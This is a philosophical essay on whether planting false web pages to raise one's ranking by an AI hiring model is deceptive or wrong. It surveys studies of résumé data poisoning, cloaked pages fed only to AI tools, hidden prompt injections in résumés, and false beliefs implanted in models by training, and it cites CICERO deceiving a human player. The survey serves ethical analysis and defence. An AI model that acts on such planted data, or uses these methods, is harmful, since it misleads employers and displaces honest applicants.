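# Is It Wrong to Deceive an AI System Whose Outputs Affect Other People?

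## The question and the case of planted web data

Moral philosophers who study deception ask when and why it is wrong to cause someone else to have a false belief. Most of the literature concerns one person deceiving another. But people can now also give false information to an AI system, whose output may help determine who gets a job interview, an insurance policy or an earlier operation. It is less obvious what is wrong with this, because the system may have no beliefs to falsify and no interests to harm, while the consequences fall on people who never encountered the false information.

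The standard case in this report is hypothetical. A government agency uses a hiring model to help fill a post. A hiring model is an AI system that scores, ranks or summarises job applicants, in this case partly from what it finds about them on the web. One applicant publishes web pages reporting an award she never won and a job she never held. These pages are planted data, because she publishes them so that the model will take them in and act on them. The model takes them in, by a route that varies between systems, and ranks her higher than it otherwise would have. The deciding officials, who use the model's output and are responsible for the appointment, see the ranking but not the pages. She gets an interview that would have gone to someone else.

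No person in this case reads anything false. The officials have never heard of the award, so they don't believe the applicant won it, and it is debatable whether a hiring model believes anything. Yet the applicant still seems to have done something wrong. Either she deceived somebody after all, or her act was wrong for another reason, perhaps because of the loss to the person she displaced or because of her own conduct.

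In *What's wrong with lying to a chatbot?* (2024), Dominic Wilkinson, a consultant neonatologist and professor of ethics at Oxford, asks readers to imagine that they are waiting for a non-urgent operation. The surgical team's chatbot asks whether their symptoms have got worse or interfere with sleep or work. Nothing has changed, but saying yes might move them up the list, and there is no human at the other end to feel bad about deceiving. Wilkinson based the example on chatbots already used by Britain's National Health Service. He also cites an experiment in which people tossed a coin and reported the number of heads, and could earn more money by reporting a higher number. The rate of cheating was three times higher when they reported to a machine than when they reported to a human. He thinks unfairness is potentially the weightiest reason against giving the false answer, since a patient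 who moves up the list because of it pushes someone else down.

The job applicant's act is harder to classify than the patient's. The patient is answering a question from the hospital, but the applicant leaves something false where a machine will pick it up, without anyone having asked her.

### Deception, lying and misleading

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers dispute almost every part of this definition, but it will do as a starting point. Two features of the definition matter for planted data. First, "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so an attempt that produces no false belief is not deception. Second, deceiving requires neither words nor an addressee. In Kant's example,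 a man packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. The victim need not be a person, as long as it can have beliefs, so chimpanzees, dogs and infants may count.

Lying is narrower in most respects. The encyclopedia's traditional definition has four conditions:

1. The liar makes a statement, in language or some other conventional sign.
2. She believes the statement to be false.
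3. She makes it to another person, the addressee.
4. She intends the addressee to believe that very statement.

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds.

Misleading is the loosest of the three ideas. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson, use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. An applicant may mislead an employer without deceiving him if her neglected web page still announces a job that fell through. People can also mislead on purpose while saying only true things, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Mary has not lied, but if John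 draws the conclusion she wants, she has deceived him. An applicant could palter in the same way with a page that truthfully places her "at the ministry in 2021" when she spent an afternoon there at a workshop.

The pages in the standard case state things the applicant knows are false, so they are not palters. Whether they are lies depends on whether she is addressing anyone, and there are three possible addressees.

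The general public is one possible addressee, since a person can lie to a general audience by publishing an untruthful report. If the applicant had hoped that recruiters would find her pages and believe them, she would be a liar in the ordinary sense. But she wrote them for the model and would be just as happy if no human ever opened them. She would probably prefer that, since a human might call the awarding body.

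The next candidate is the model, which the traditional definition of lying excludes. The encyclopedia lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things one cannot lie to, although it also mentions objectors who think one can.

The remaining possibility is that the applicant is addressing the officials through the model. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who types false answers into a bank's cash machine lies to the people at the bank through the machine. The standard case differs because the hiring model passes on a ranking, not the sentence about the award. The officials come to think that the applicant is stronger than she is, but not that she won a prize. She doesn't need them to think she won one, so the fourth condition fails along with the third. If the model produced a written summary that mentioned the award, her case would be much closer to the bank customer's.

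Planted data also lacks the breach of faith that several philosophers regard as the core of lying. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a liar works by getting the victim to place faith in her, so every lie breaches that faith. A false page made to look like an awarding body's own site works as fake evidence, much as the packed bag does, and does not invite anyone to trust the applicant.

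The standard case is still deception, because she intentionally caused the officials to hold a false belief about how the applicants compare. They never saw the pages, but deception doesn't have to be addressed to anyone, so planted data can deceive people without being a lie to any of them. This conclusion depends on officials looking at the ranking and believing something because of it, which doesn't happen in every hiring process.

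### Harming, wronging and acting badly

Calling an act "wrong" can mean several things, and the case of planted data is confusing partly because they come apart in it.

To harm someone is to leave them worse off. A baker who opens a better shop across the road harms the old baker, who loses half his customers, but does not wrong him. To wrong someone is to give that person in particular grounds for complaint. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, says that the victim of a wrong may usually demand something in response, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation. One can also wrong people without harming them. A husband who has an affair wrongs his wife even if she never discovers it or suffers from it. Undiscovered infidelity is a stock example, also used on AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer readers' questions. Some theories tie every wrong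 to somebody's interests, so their defenders have to explain which interest a harmless wrong goes against. The discussion note *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* defends such theories by arguing that these cases are a problem for them only given a significant further assumption about how interests and wrongs are related.

It also seems possible to act badly without wronging anyone. Hill (1983), in *Ideals of human excellence and preserving natural environments*, tells of a wealthy man who bought a house with a garden and a huge old avocado tree, cut it all down because he wanted more sun and less mowing, and covered the yard with asphalt. The property was his, but Hill suggests that, besides considering rights and social utility, we should ask what sort of person would do such a thing.

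In the standard case, the displaced applicant has lost something, but so has anyone who comes second to an honest candidate, and they have no complaint against the winner. The loss alone therefore doesn't show that planting the pages wronged anyone. We also have to explain how this loss differs from the old baker's. The natural answer is that a falsehood caused it, which returns us to the question of what is wrong with the falsehood.

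The falsehood and the loss also reach different people. The same problem arose in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad Company*, in which a railway employee carelessly pushed a passenger, the passenger dropped a parcel of fireworks, and the explosion brought a heavy scale down on a woman elsewhere on the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty of care because nobody could have foreseen danger to her, and any carelessness was towards the passenger. Slavny thinks the moral version of this rule is mistaken. Suppose a man sets off an explosion in a quarry without fencing out the hikers who often pass through. The hikers escape, but an unpredictable storm blows in a paraglider from miles away, and the blast injures her. On Slavny's view, the man wrongs the paraglider too, even though his fault was towards the hikers. Rival applicants hardly need so broad a rule to count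 as wronged, since anybody who applies for a public post knows that others are applying, even if she can't name them. The rule could matter more for people who use the agency's services and end up with a less able official, because the applicant may never have thought about them.

### Three accounts of what is wrong with deception

On the harm-based account, deception is wrong because it harms people's interests or can be expected to. Those harmed may include people who believe the falsehood and third parties, such as rival applicants and users of the public service, who neither deceive anyone nor receive any message from the deceiver. If nobody stands to lose anything, now or later, this account gives no reason to object.

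On the respect-based account, deception wrongs the people it deceives by bypassing their judgement, even if they lose nothing. Wilkinson describes this wrong as failing to respect another person's rational agency, or as using the person as a means to an end. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius built a similar idea into his definition of lying. He held that a lie, strictly speaking, violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so one cannot lie to somebody who has no such right.

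On the agent-based account, the deception is wrong because of the deceiver's motive, the principle she acts on or the character her act expresses, regardless of the consequences. "Agent" here has the philosophical sense of the one who acts, who in the standard case is the job applicant. It does not mean an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Their supporters may well agree that the applicant acted wrongly in the standard case, but they would give different reasons, and those reasons matter once the facts change.

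### Five variants of the case

Each of the following keeps the false web pages and alters something else.

| Case | What happens | Feature that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unused case | The model is on trial, nobody uses its output, and the applicant knows this | No person stands to gain or lose by the ranking |
| Failed case | The agency's filter discards the pages before they can affect the ranking | The plan comes to nothing, though the applicant meant it to work |
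| Automatic case | The model shortlists and rejects applicants, and no official reviews its output | No official forms a belief on the strength of the ranking |
| Correcting case | The model wrongly marks down a qualified applicant, and her false page lifts her only to the rank that a fair assessment would give | The ranking ends up right |
| Smear case | The false page is about a rival and lowers the rival's rank | The falsehood has a particular person as its target |

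In the unused case, the applicant's knowledge matters as much as the fact that the ranking is only a trial. If she believed the ranking counted, she would be trying to take a place from somebody, and would differ from the applicant in the standard case only in being mistaken. Since she knows it does not count, any objection to what she does must rest on the model, her own conduct or a more remote effect, such as a habit she carries into her dealings with people.

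Nobody ends up worse off in the failed case either, but this time because a filter stopped pages that she expected to work. By the definition above, she deceived no one. Whether she still acted wrongly on the harm-based account depends on whether we take that account to be about the harm an act does or the harm one could have expected from it.

The automatic case no longer involves the people whose false belief made the standard case count as deception, but a rival still loses an interview. If the hiring model has no beliefs either, nobody has a false belief about the applicants, so anyone who thinks the rival has the same complaint as before cannot base it on someone having been deceived.

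The correcting case raises nearly the opposite difficulty. The page is still false, but an official who looks at the ranking may well form a true belief about where the applicant belongs, and no rival loses a place he would have been entitled to under a fair assessment. If she still did something wrong, it has to do with the means she used, or perhaps with her deciding for herself what a fair assessment would have given her.

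In the smear case, the applicant picks one rival and publishes something false about him, rather than merely knowing that she has rivals. He would presumably have grounds to complain about the page even if the model ignored it and he got the job.

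## How false web data can change a hiring decision

The applicant in the standard case controls only the first step, publishing the false pages. Four more things have to happen before the pages get her an interview, and any of them can fail.

1. The model has to take the page in. Its developer may have included the page in the training data, or the model may find it by searching the web while it assesses her. Neither happens if the agency's system reads only what applicants submit, if the search returns other pages instead, or if a filter discards the page, as in the failed case.
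2. The model has to connect the page with her and let it affect her summary or score. It may confuse her with a namesake or find a better source that contradicts the page. The award may also count for nothing under the agency's criteria.
3. The higher score has to carry her onto the shortlist. If she was going to be on it anyway, or is still too far down, the page changes nothing.
4. The deciding official has to go along with the ranking. An official who asks for proof of the award may put her back where she was.

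Researchers and reporters have shown, in separate work, that false pages can get into a model's answers and that they can change a ranking. Most of this work, described below, used invented people, and none of it traced a planted page to a government appointment.

### Getting the page into the model

A slower way to deceive a model is to plant false data in its training set. In *Fake Resume Attacks*, Yamashita, Tran and Lee (2024) studied job platforms such as LinkedIn, where users write their own career histories and the platform seldom checks them. A platform can train a model on these histories to predict where each person will work next, then use the predictions to suggest companies to job seekers and candidates to recruiters. The researchers took about 20,000 real résumés from a career platform and added realistic false ones to the training data. They tested whether the false résumés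 could make three prediction models recommend a chosen company more often, recommend it less often, or put chosen job seekers on more companies' shortlists.

Even a few false résumés shifted the results. The researchers' measure of the attacker's improvement reached at most 1.32 when they injected false résumés at a rate of 0.1%, 4.98 at 1% and 23.17 at 10%. But these were offline tests of specialised models, and the method needs a batch of invented people, not just one false page. Developers train general-purpose language models on far more text and stop collecting it well before an agency uses the model, so an applicant who wants a job that is open this month has little reason to rely on planting false training data.

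When candidates compete for a single vacancy, each one gains whenever a stronger rival drops, as in the smear case. Yamashita and colleagues left attempts to push a particular job seeker down out of their main discussion, on the grounds that attackers would gain nothing directly. That may be true on a platform with a huge number of users.

False claims on the web can reach AI answers through search within a day. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his little-visited personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to anyone who asked. He had also made up traffic police who were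 good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them, Google's AI summary described an officer in Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

Germain's test was not a controlled experiment, and he had picked a subject that no other page covered. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later tried to take the hot-dog title from him with an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain thought this was probably because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was untrue. Like the hot-dog title, an invented award has no rival account to contradict it. An invented job at a real employer is riskier to claim, since the employer may have published a list of its staff.

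### Changing the ranking

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports the test closest to the standard case. Researchers at SPLX, a company that sells security for AI systems, invented a job, a set of criteria and five candidates, and put each candidate's résumé on a separate web page. They asked Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can search the web and read pages, to score the candidates out of 100. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor. The fifth, for a candidate called Natalie Carter, showed people a modest résumé and showed AI tools one with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Showing machines a different page from the one people see is called cloaking, and search engines have dealt with it for years.

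Carter came first with 88 points. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that human visitors would have seen, she came last with 26. The other candidates scored 78, 38, 34 and 27 both times, so the false data kept the runner-up out of first place even though her own résumé hadn't changed.

This is good evidence that a false page can move someone from the bottom of a ranking to the top, but it has limits. SPLX has an interest in showing that AI systems need protection, and it published only one pair of rankings. It also reported no ranking by human recruiters, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, likewise attributed Carter's lowest score to AI models. The researchers gave the model live web pages first and downloaded files second, although the four unchanged scores suggest that this made no difference. More importantly for the standard case, they gave the model the candidates'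 own pages to assess, whereas the applicant who plants a page about an award has to hope that the agency's model will look for it.

Her pages are not cloaked, either, so an official who followed a link to the award would read the same false claim as the model and could call the awarding body to check it. If she had cloaked them, he would have seen an honest page and might have wondered why her score was so high.

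SPLX also tested something like the smear case. Its researchers built a website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane, that showed human visitors a normal portfolio and showed AI tools a damning profile with made-up project failures and ethical violations. Atlas and other tools repeated the damning version, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity, an AI search tool, flagged the inconsistency. But the false profile was on Quortane's own site, and a rival would normally have to publish it elsewhere, where it would compete with whatever she had put online about herself.

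### Hidden text in real applications

Applicants already try to influence hiring models with material that they don't expect people to see. They usually put it in the résumé, in white type on a white background or in letters too small to notice. Software that extracts the text still picks it up. This differs from planting web pages because the applicant hands the document to the employer, but both methods rely on the model reading something that the official doesn't.

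Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector first found text that a reader couldn't see, using checks such as type size and contrast with the background. A language model then classified each passage as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% for résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs and 0.91% for those from employers' applicant-tracking systems.

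More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden data, such as lists of skills, past experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The rest contained instructions, for example to recommend hiring the applicant. A false award page works like hidden data because it gives the model information that favours the applicant without instructing it to recommend them.

Hidden text can be true, however, as when an applicant hides a list of programming languages she knows. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) reported for Duke that the project was not meant to verify the résumés' claims and that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. The 1% therefore measures suspicious résumés rather than deceptive applicants.

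Zhang and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed cases, but it also flagged some résumés wrongly. They estimated from manual checks that 86.1% of its flags were correct, which would put the rate nearer 0.9% if that held for all the résumés. They also inspected 100 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found no hidden manipulation. That result is still compatible with manipulation in up to about 3% of the résumés that passed, so the true figure could be several times the one they reported.

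ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, finds hidden text much more often. In an October 2025 New York Times article, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, the firm's head of data analytics estimated that it finds such text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated in the same article that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

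Part of the gap may come from what each firm counts. ManpowerGroup's figure is for hidden text, whereas Zhang's team designed their detector to discard accidents of formatting, though it still flagged some decorative lettering and watermark fragments. This can't explain the whole gap, because the detector's first stage found suspicious text in only about 2% of résumés. The two firms may also attract different applicants, and their software may define "hidden" differently. Some of the hireEZ résumés date from 2019, while ManpowerGroup's figure is recent. A ManpowerGroup executive gave the 10% figure to a newspaper, without the published method and manual checks that make it possible to assess the hireEZ figure.

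It is also unclear whether the practice is still spreading. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of résumés using the trick stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about it. In the matching product, the number of such résumés kept rising because many more people were applying. Kingery says the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, which is compatible with the falling share if the statement refers to the number of résumés.

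The researchers did not test whether the hidden text worked, because their data contained no hiring outcomes and they did not want to risk harming applicants by experimenting on systems in use. The available evidence comes from applicants' own stories. One recent graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview after sending her ordinary résumé to roughly 60 employers. She then added hidden prompts, applied for about 30 more jobs and got six interviews, one of which may well have led to her current job. But she was applying for different jobs at a different time, so the prompts may not account for the whole change.

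Recruiters also catch hidden instructions in résumés. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found one addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of a résumé only because he had changed all the type to black. The applicant didn't get the job. Some recruiters automatically reject anyone they catch, so an instruction that works on the model can still get the applicant rejected by the person who reads its output.

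### Officials who review and officials who ratify

The US federal government is now encouraging its agencies to use AI in hiring. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is responsible for federal hiring policy. His memorandum of 27 August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), advised agencies to adopt AI throughout the process. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said that agencies had been overly cautious about the rules. Hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

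The memo requires agencies to take precautions with "high impact" uses of AI, such as testing the system before use and monitoring it for adverse effects, or to seek a waiver. A use is high impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to employment. Government rules presume that screening job applicants is high impact, but an agency can overcome the presumption by documenting that its own use is not.

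Under Kupor's test, whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what in fact justifies the decision. The output is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the application and its supporting documents, judges them against the requirements, and would reach the same result from those documents alone. But if officials in practice "ratify" outputs without independently reviewing the record, the output is a principal basis, even if the written procedure includes a human review.

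The officials in the standard case are ratifying, since they see the ranking but not what produced it. Kupor also lets agencies treat scores as lower impact only if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own responses. A score that rose because of a page on the open web would fail this condition, so the agency would probably have to treat its hiring model as high impact. It could still use the model, but it would have to take precautions. The same applies to the automatic case, where no official reviews the output.

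Tracing a score shows where it came from, but not whether the claim behind it is true. If the applicant also lists the invented award in her application, the score does trace to her own response. An official who reads the whole file will see the award there, and if he looks it up, he will find a web page that appears to confirm it. He would have to ask the awarding body to find out that she never received it.

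A careful review can also miss the applicant who loses a place on the shortlist. An official who reads the files of five shortlisted applicants may never open the sixth. Kupor asks for particular attention to determinations that would remove someone from consideration, but a rival who slips from fifth place to sixth may have met every requirement and missed the shortlist only because of his rank.

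Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that the test lets influential systems escape the precautions. He told FedScoop that an agency may not class a tool as high impact even when it significantly affects the outcome (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). One of his examples is AI that assesses and summarises individual applicants. Kupor would presumably answer that the official must be able to justify the decision from the record. But an official who has already read that an applicant is outstanding may find it hard to know what he would have concluded from the documents alone.

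The government has also begun to use AI earlier in the hiring process. In September 2026 CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported, citing unnamed officials, that a trial would begin within days for applicants to Tech Force, which recruits technology specialists into two-year government posts. AI agents on a platform called CodeSignal would ask standardised questions, record the answers and summarise them for hiring managers. As CBS News described it, the system works from what applicants say in the interview. Someone who invents a past job there is closer to Wilkinson's patient, who gives a false answer to the hospital's chatbot, than to an applicant who plants a web page. The hiring manager can also check the summary against the recording.

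Several agencies can consider the same Tech Force candidates through shared lists. One agency processes the applications and does some of the vetting, and other agencies choose from the people who pass. In April 2026, before the interview trial, FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that three such lists contained just over 700 people. By November the programme had taken on about 500 engineers, according to Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. If a false claim gets an applicant onto a shared list, the officials who later consider her may not work for the agency that was supposed to check the claim.

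## Whether an AI system can be deceived

The applicant's false page reaches the hiring model before it affects anyone's opinion of her. It is natural to say that she fooled the model, but this may be only a figure of speech. Someone who thinks so can argue as follows:

1. Deceiving something means causing it to have a false belief.
2. A hiring model has no beliefs.
3. Therefore nobody can deceive a hiring model, and an applicant who plants data for it is only tampering with a device.

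A person can turn on the heating in a warm room by holding an ice cube against the thermostat. Nobody thinks that the thermostat then believes the room is cold, or that the person has wronged it. On this argument, the applicant has done the same kind of thing to a more complicated machine.

One can resist the argument by defining deception so that it doesn't require belief, or by holding that some hiring models have beliefs. The word "only" needs a separate defence, since people can do serious wrong by tampering with devices.

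### Deception without belief

The traditional definition of deception applies only to victims that can have beliefs. Many of the disputes about it concern the deceiver rather than the victim. Thomas Carson, for example, thinks a deceiver need not believe that what he says is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's definition, which still requires that she believed him.

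AI researchers have relaxed the definition for the deceiver too. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve something other than the truth. They don't require the deceiving AI system to have beliefs or goals. One of their examples is CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, which agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would help defend it. The human playing England could certainly have a false belief. When an applicant plants data, the target is a machine, and this definition doesn't help to show that the applicant deceived it, because the target must still have a false belief.

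Biologists often use the word "deception" without assuming that either party has beliefs. Some Australian orchids give off the scent of a female wasp, and a male that tries to mate with one flower carries its pollen to the next. Biologists call this sexual deception, although the orchid has no intentions and the wasp may have no beliefs.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a mathematical definition that covers such cases in his 2010 book *Signals*. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, restate it using a measure of how much a signal m changes the probability of a state of the world q:

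I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

Suppose a male wasp has a one in ten chance of finding a female at a given spot, and a six in ten chance where he smells a female's scent, because most of the scent comes from real females. The scent then carries log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 2.6 bits, of information that a female is there. If the scent comes from an orchid and no female is there, the signal is misinformation, because it has raised the probability of something false.

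Misinformation alone could be an honest mistake, so Skyrms adds two conditions. The sender must do better, and the receiver worse, than if the receiver had done what was best for itself given the facts. Both must hold systematically for signals of that type. The orchid's signal fits this definition because the orchid gets its pollen carried while the wasp wastes its time.

Skyrms's definition fits a hiring model less easily. The false page raises the probability that the applicant won the award, and she gains from it. But a hiring model has nothing to lose that is comparable to a wasp's chance to reproduce. We could treat the model's errors as its loss, measured by the standard its developers trained it to meet, or we could count the agency's loss. If we count the agency's loss, however, the agency looks like the real receiver, and the model is more like the agency's sense organ. In the correcting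 case, where the false page lifts a qualified applicant only to the rank she deserves, the agency loses nothing by the ranking, so she would not have deceived the agency on this definition.

Artiga and Paternotte reject these conditions about gain and loss, though they agree that deceivers usually gain and victims usually lose. They also deny that deception needs a signal. Some caterpillars have a rear end that looks like a snake's head, and a bird that mistakes one for a snake has not received a signal in the biologist's usual sense. On their account, a thing is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in something else. They want one definition to cover both evolved and planned tricks. The applicant's page easily meets this definition, even in the correcting case, because she made the page so that the model would contain false information about her.

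Under this definition, she can deceive a hiring model whether or not it has beliefs. But the orchid also deceives the wasp and does nothing wrong. So the fact that she deceived the model in this sense isn't enough to show that she wronged it or anyone else.

The biological definitions still draw attention to a morally relevant fact, that deception depends on honest signals. The orchid's scent works because enough of the scent in the area comes from real females. If nearly all of it came from orchids, males that ignored it would do better. False award pages likewise work because most award pages are true, and each false one makes the true ones slightly less useful to honest applicants. Someone who poured coffee into the agency's server might also change the ranking, but she would not be taking advantage of anybody's honesty. This is a reason to treat planted data differently from simple damage,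 though it concerns the people who publish and rely on true pages.

On the traditional definition, lying depends on who the speaker thinks she is addressing, so a person who mistakes a waxwork for a human being can lie to it. An applicant who mistakes a recruitment chatbot for a human recruiter can likewise lie to it, but she can deceive it in the traditional sense only if it can actually have beliefs.

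### What it would take for a model to believe something

On dispositional views, believing that the award is genuine means being disposed to behave as though it were. A believer says that it is genuine when asked, draws conclusions from that, and is surprised if the supposed recipient is missing from the list of winners. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends such a view, thinks that people often match the pattern only in part, and that there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe something. A post on the Alignment Forum, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, similarly says that language models lack crisp beliefs and have something more like a collection of belief-like tendencies in their behaviour.

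Interpretive views start from how an observer makes sense of a system. Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player does this when she expects the computer to protect its queen. Dennett applied the idea even to thermostats, though he thought there was much less to say about what a thermostat believes. Someone who holds this view has good reason to credit a capable language model with beliefs, because it is hard to predict what the model will write without asking what it takes to be true.

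Sceptics want more than useful predictions before they say a system has beliefs. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argued in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model predicts which words are likely to come next, and that this is different from judging what is true. On his account, a believer must be able to check its beliefs against the world and revise them. He thought it made more sense to speak of belief when a system could interact with the world. A hiring model can at least look for a second source if it searches the web, but not if it only scores the text it receives.

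Suppose an agency uses a program that adds five points for each award. It will add five points for an invented award too, but the award will have no other effect on the program. We can't ask it whether the applicant has won anything, or find that the award has changed its estimate of her talent. A dispositional theorist would find almost none of the pattern that makes up belief, and Dennett's method wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict by reading the rule. The argument that planting data only tampers with a device is most convincing for a program like this. It is less convincing for a language model, which may use the same claim in many different answers.

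### Training a model on something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far a language model uses a false claim once it has learned it. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the most successful method, they used AI to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented the claim as true, then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

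One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant, without mentioning the claim. For example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the truth or the falsehood, and skipped ambiguous answers. The trained models often answered as though the implanted claims were true. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

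The researchers then tested whether the models would abandon the implanted claims when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Most of the implanted claims survived, and some models tried to persuade the second model that the claims were true. Longer reasoning made little difference when the researchers implanted claims in a model designed to reason at length.

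The results were worse for claims that flatly contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's talk of partial matches would lead us to expect this mixed behaviour, and it would be odd to insist that the model simply believed the law or didn't.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. A general-purpose probe classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model implanted with many claims at once, could tell most of the falsehoods from real knowledge. It failed on the most plausible ones, missing all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three out of five about earlier news.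 The researchers note that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the invented documents may leave traces unrelated to truth.

An invented award resembles the plausible claims, because nothing the model has learned contradicts it. But the results overstate what an applicant could do, since she can't easily publish 40,000 pages. The untrained model also tended to favor the falsehoods about later events, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, which made the false versions look more likely.

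A belief should also affect related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. A LessWrong post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, used probes to test this on two smaller models. In the model with about three billion parameters, the false claim affected related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. In the eight-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the claim did not always have much effect on related ones.

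Another experiment gives the sceptic better evidence. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that training a language model on documents that say a claim is false can make it treat the claim as true. Ars Technica reported figures for one model, Qwen, in *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Across six false statements, Qwen's average rate of apparent belief rose from 2.5% to 92.4% after training on documents that asserted them. When the documents included explicit warnings, the rate still reached 88.6%.

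People sometimes remember a rumour and forget that someone denied it, but a reader who saw a warning on every document would not usually come to believe the claim. The result suggests that repetition in training can give a model something like a belief even if the model has not accepted anyone's word. If the effect carried over to ordinary web pages, an applicant might get a model to credit her with an award by planting many pages that truthfully denied she had won it. She would be using true statements to cause a false belief, as a palterer does, but no human reader would be misled.

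### Reading something false in context

The hiring model in the standard case is more likely to find the page by searching the web than to have learned about the award in training. The page then becomes part of the text the model uses to assess her. Slocum and colleagues tested something similar by writing persuasive instructions that presented the false claim as true. The model used the claim in related tasks, much as the trained models did. But it often gave up the claim when the researchers asked it to scrutinise what it had been told or when another model argued against the claim.

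Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how often a model acts on a false claim in its prompt without citing the prompt as the source. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believed the claim. An unmodified version of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, met this standard in 9% of its answers to simple questions, because when its answers agreed with a claim, they nearly always cited the prompt. The researchers then trained the model on documents about other false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. After training on 10,000 claims, the rate rose to 86% for claims not used in training.

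Claims about events after the model's training data ended were an exception. The model had no knowledge of its own about these events, and even after the special training it tended to attribute the claims to its prompt. An obscure applicant's award is similar, and a hiring model that reads her page may well write that she won it "according to the awarding body's website" and raise her score.

A human clerk could do the same. Suppose he copies awards from application forms into a spreadsheet and sorts the applicants by how many they have. He accepts each claim for the purposes of his job, but he may have no opinion about whether it is true. Philosophers of language distinguish accepting a claim from believing it. The encyclopedia gives an example from Robert Stalnaker in which two party guests talk about "the man drinking a martini" even though both know his glass contains something else.

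The applicant needs only the clerk's acceptance, since his sorting will put her near the top whatever he thinks. But acceptance falls short of belief, so it isn't enough for deception in the traditional sense. If the clerk later learned that the award was invented, he could truthfully say that he had never thought she won it. His manager, however, concluded from the spreadsheet that she was the best candidate, and so did form a belief about her merits.

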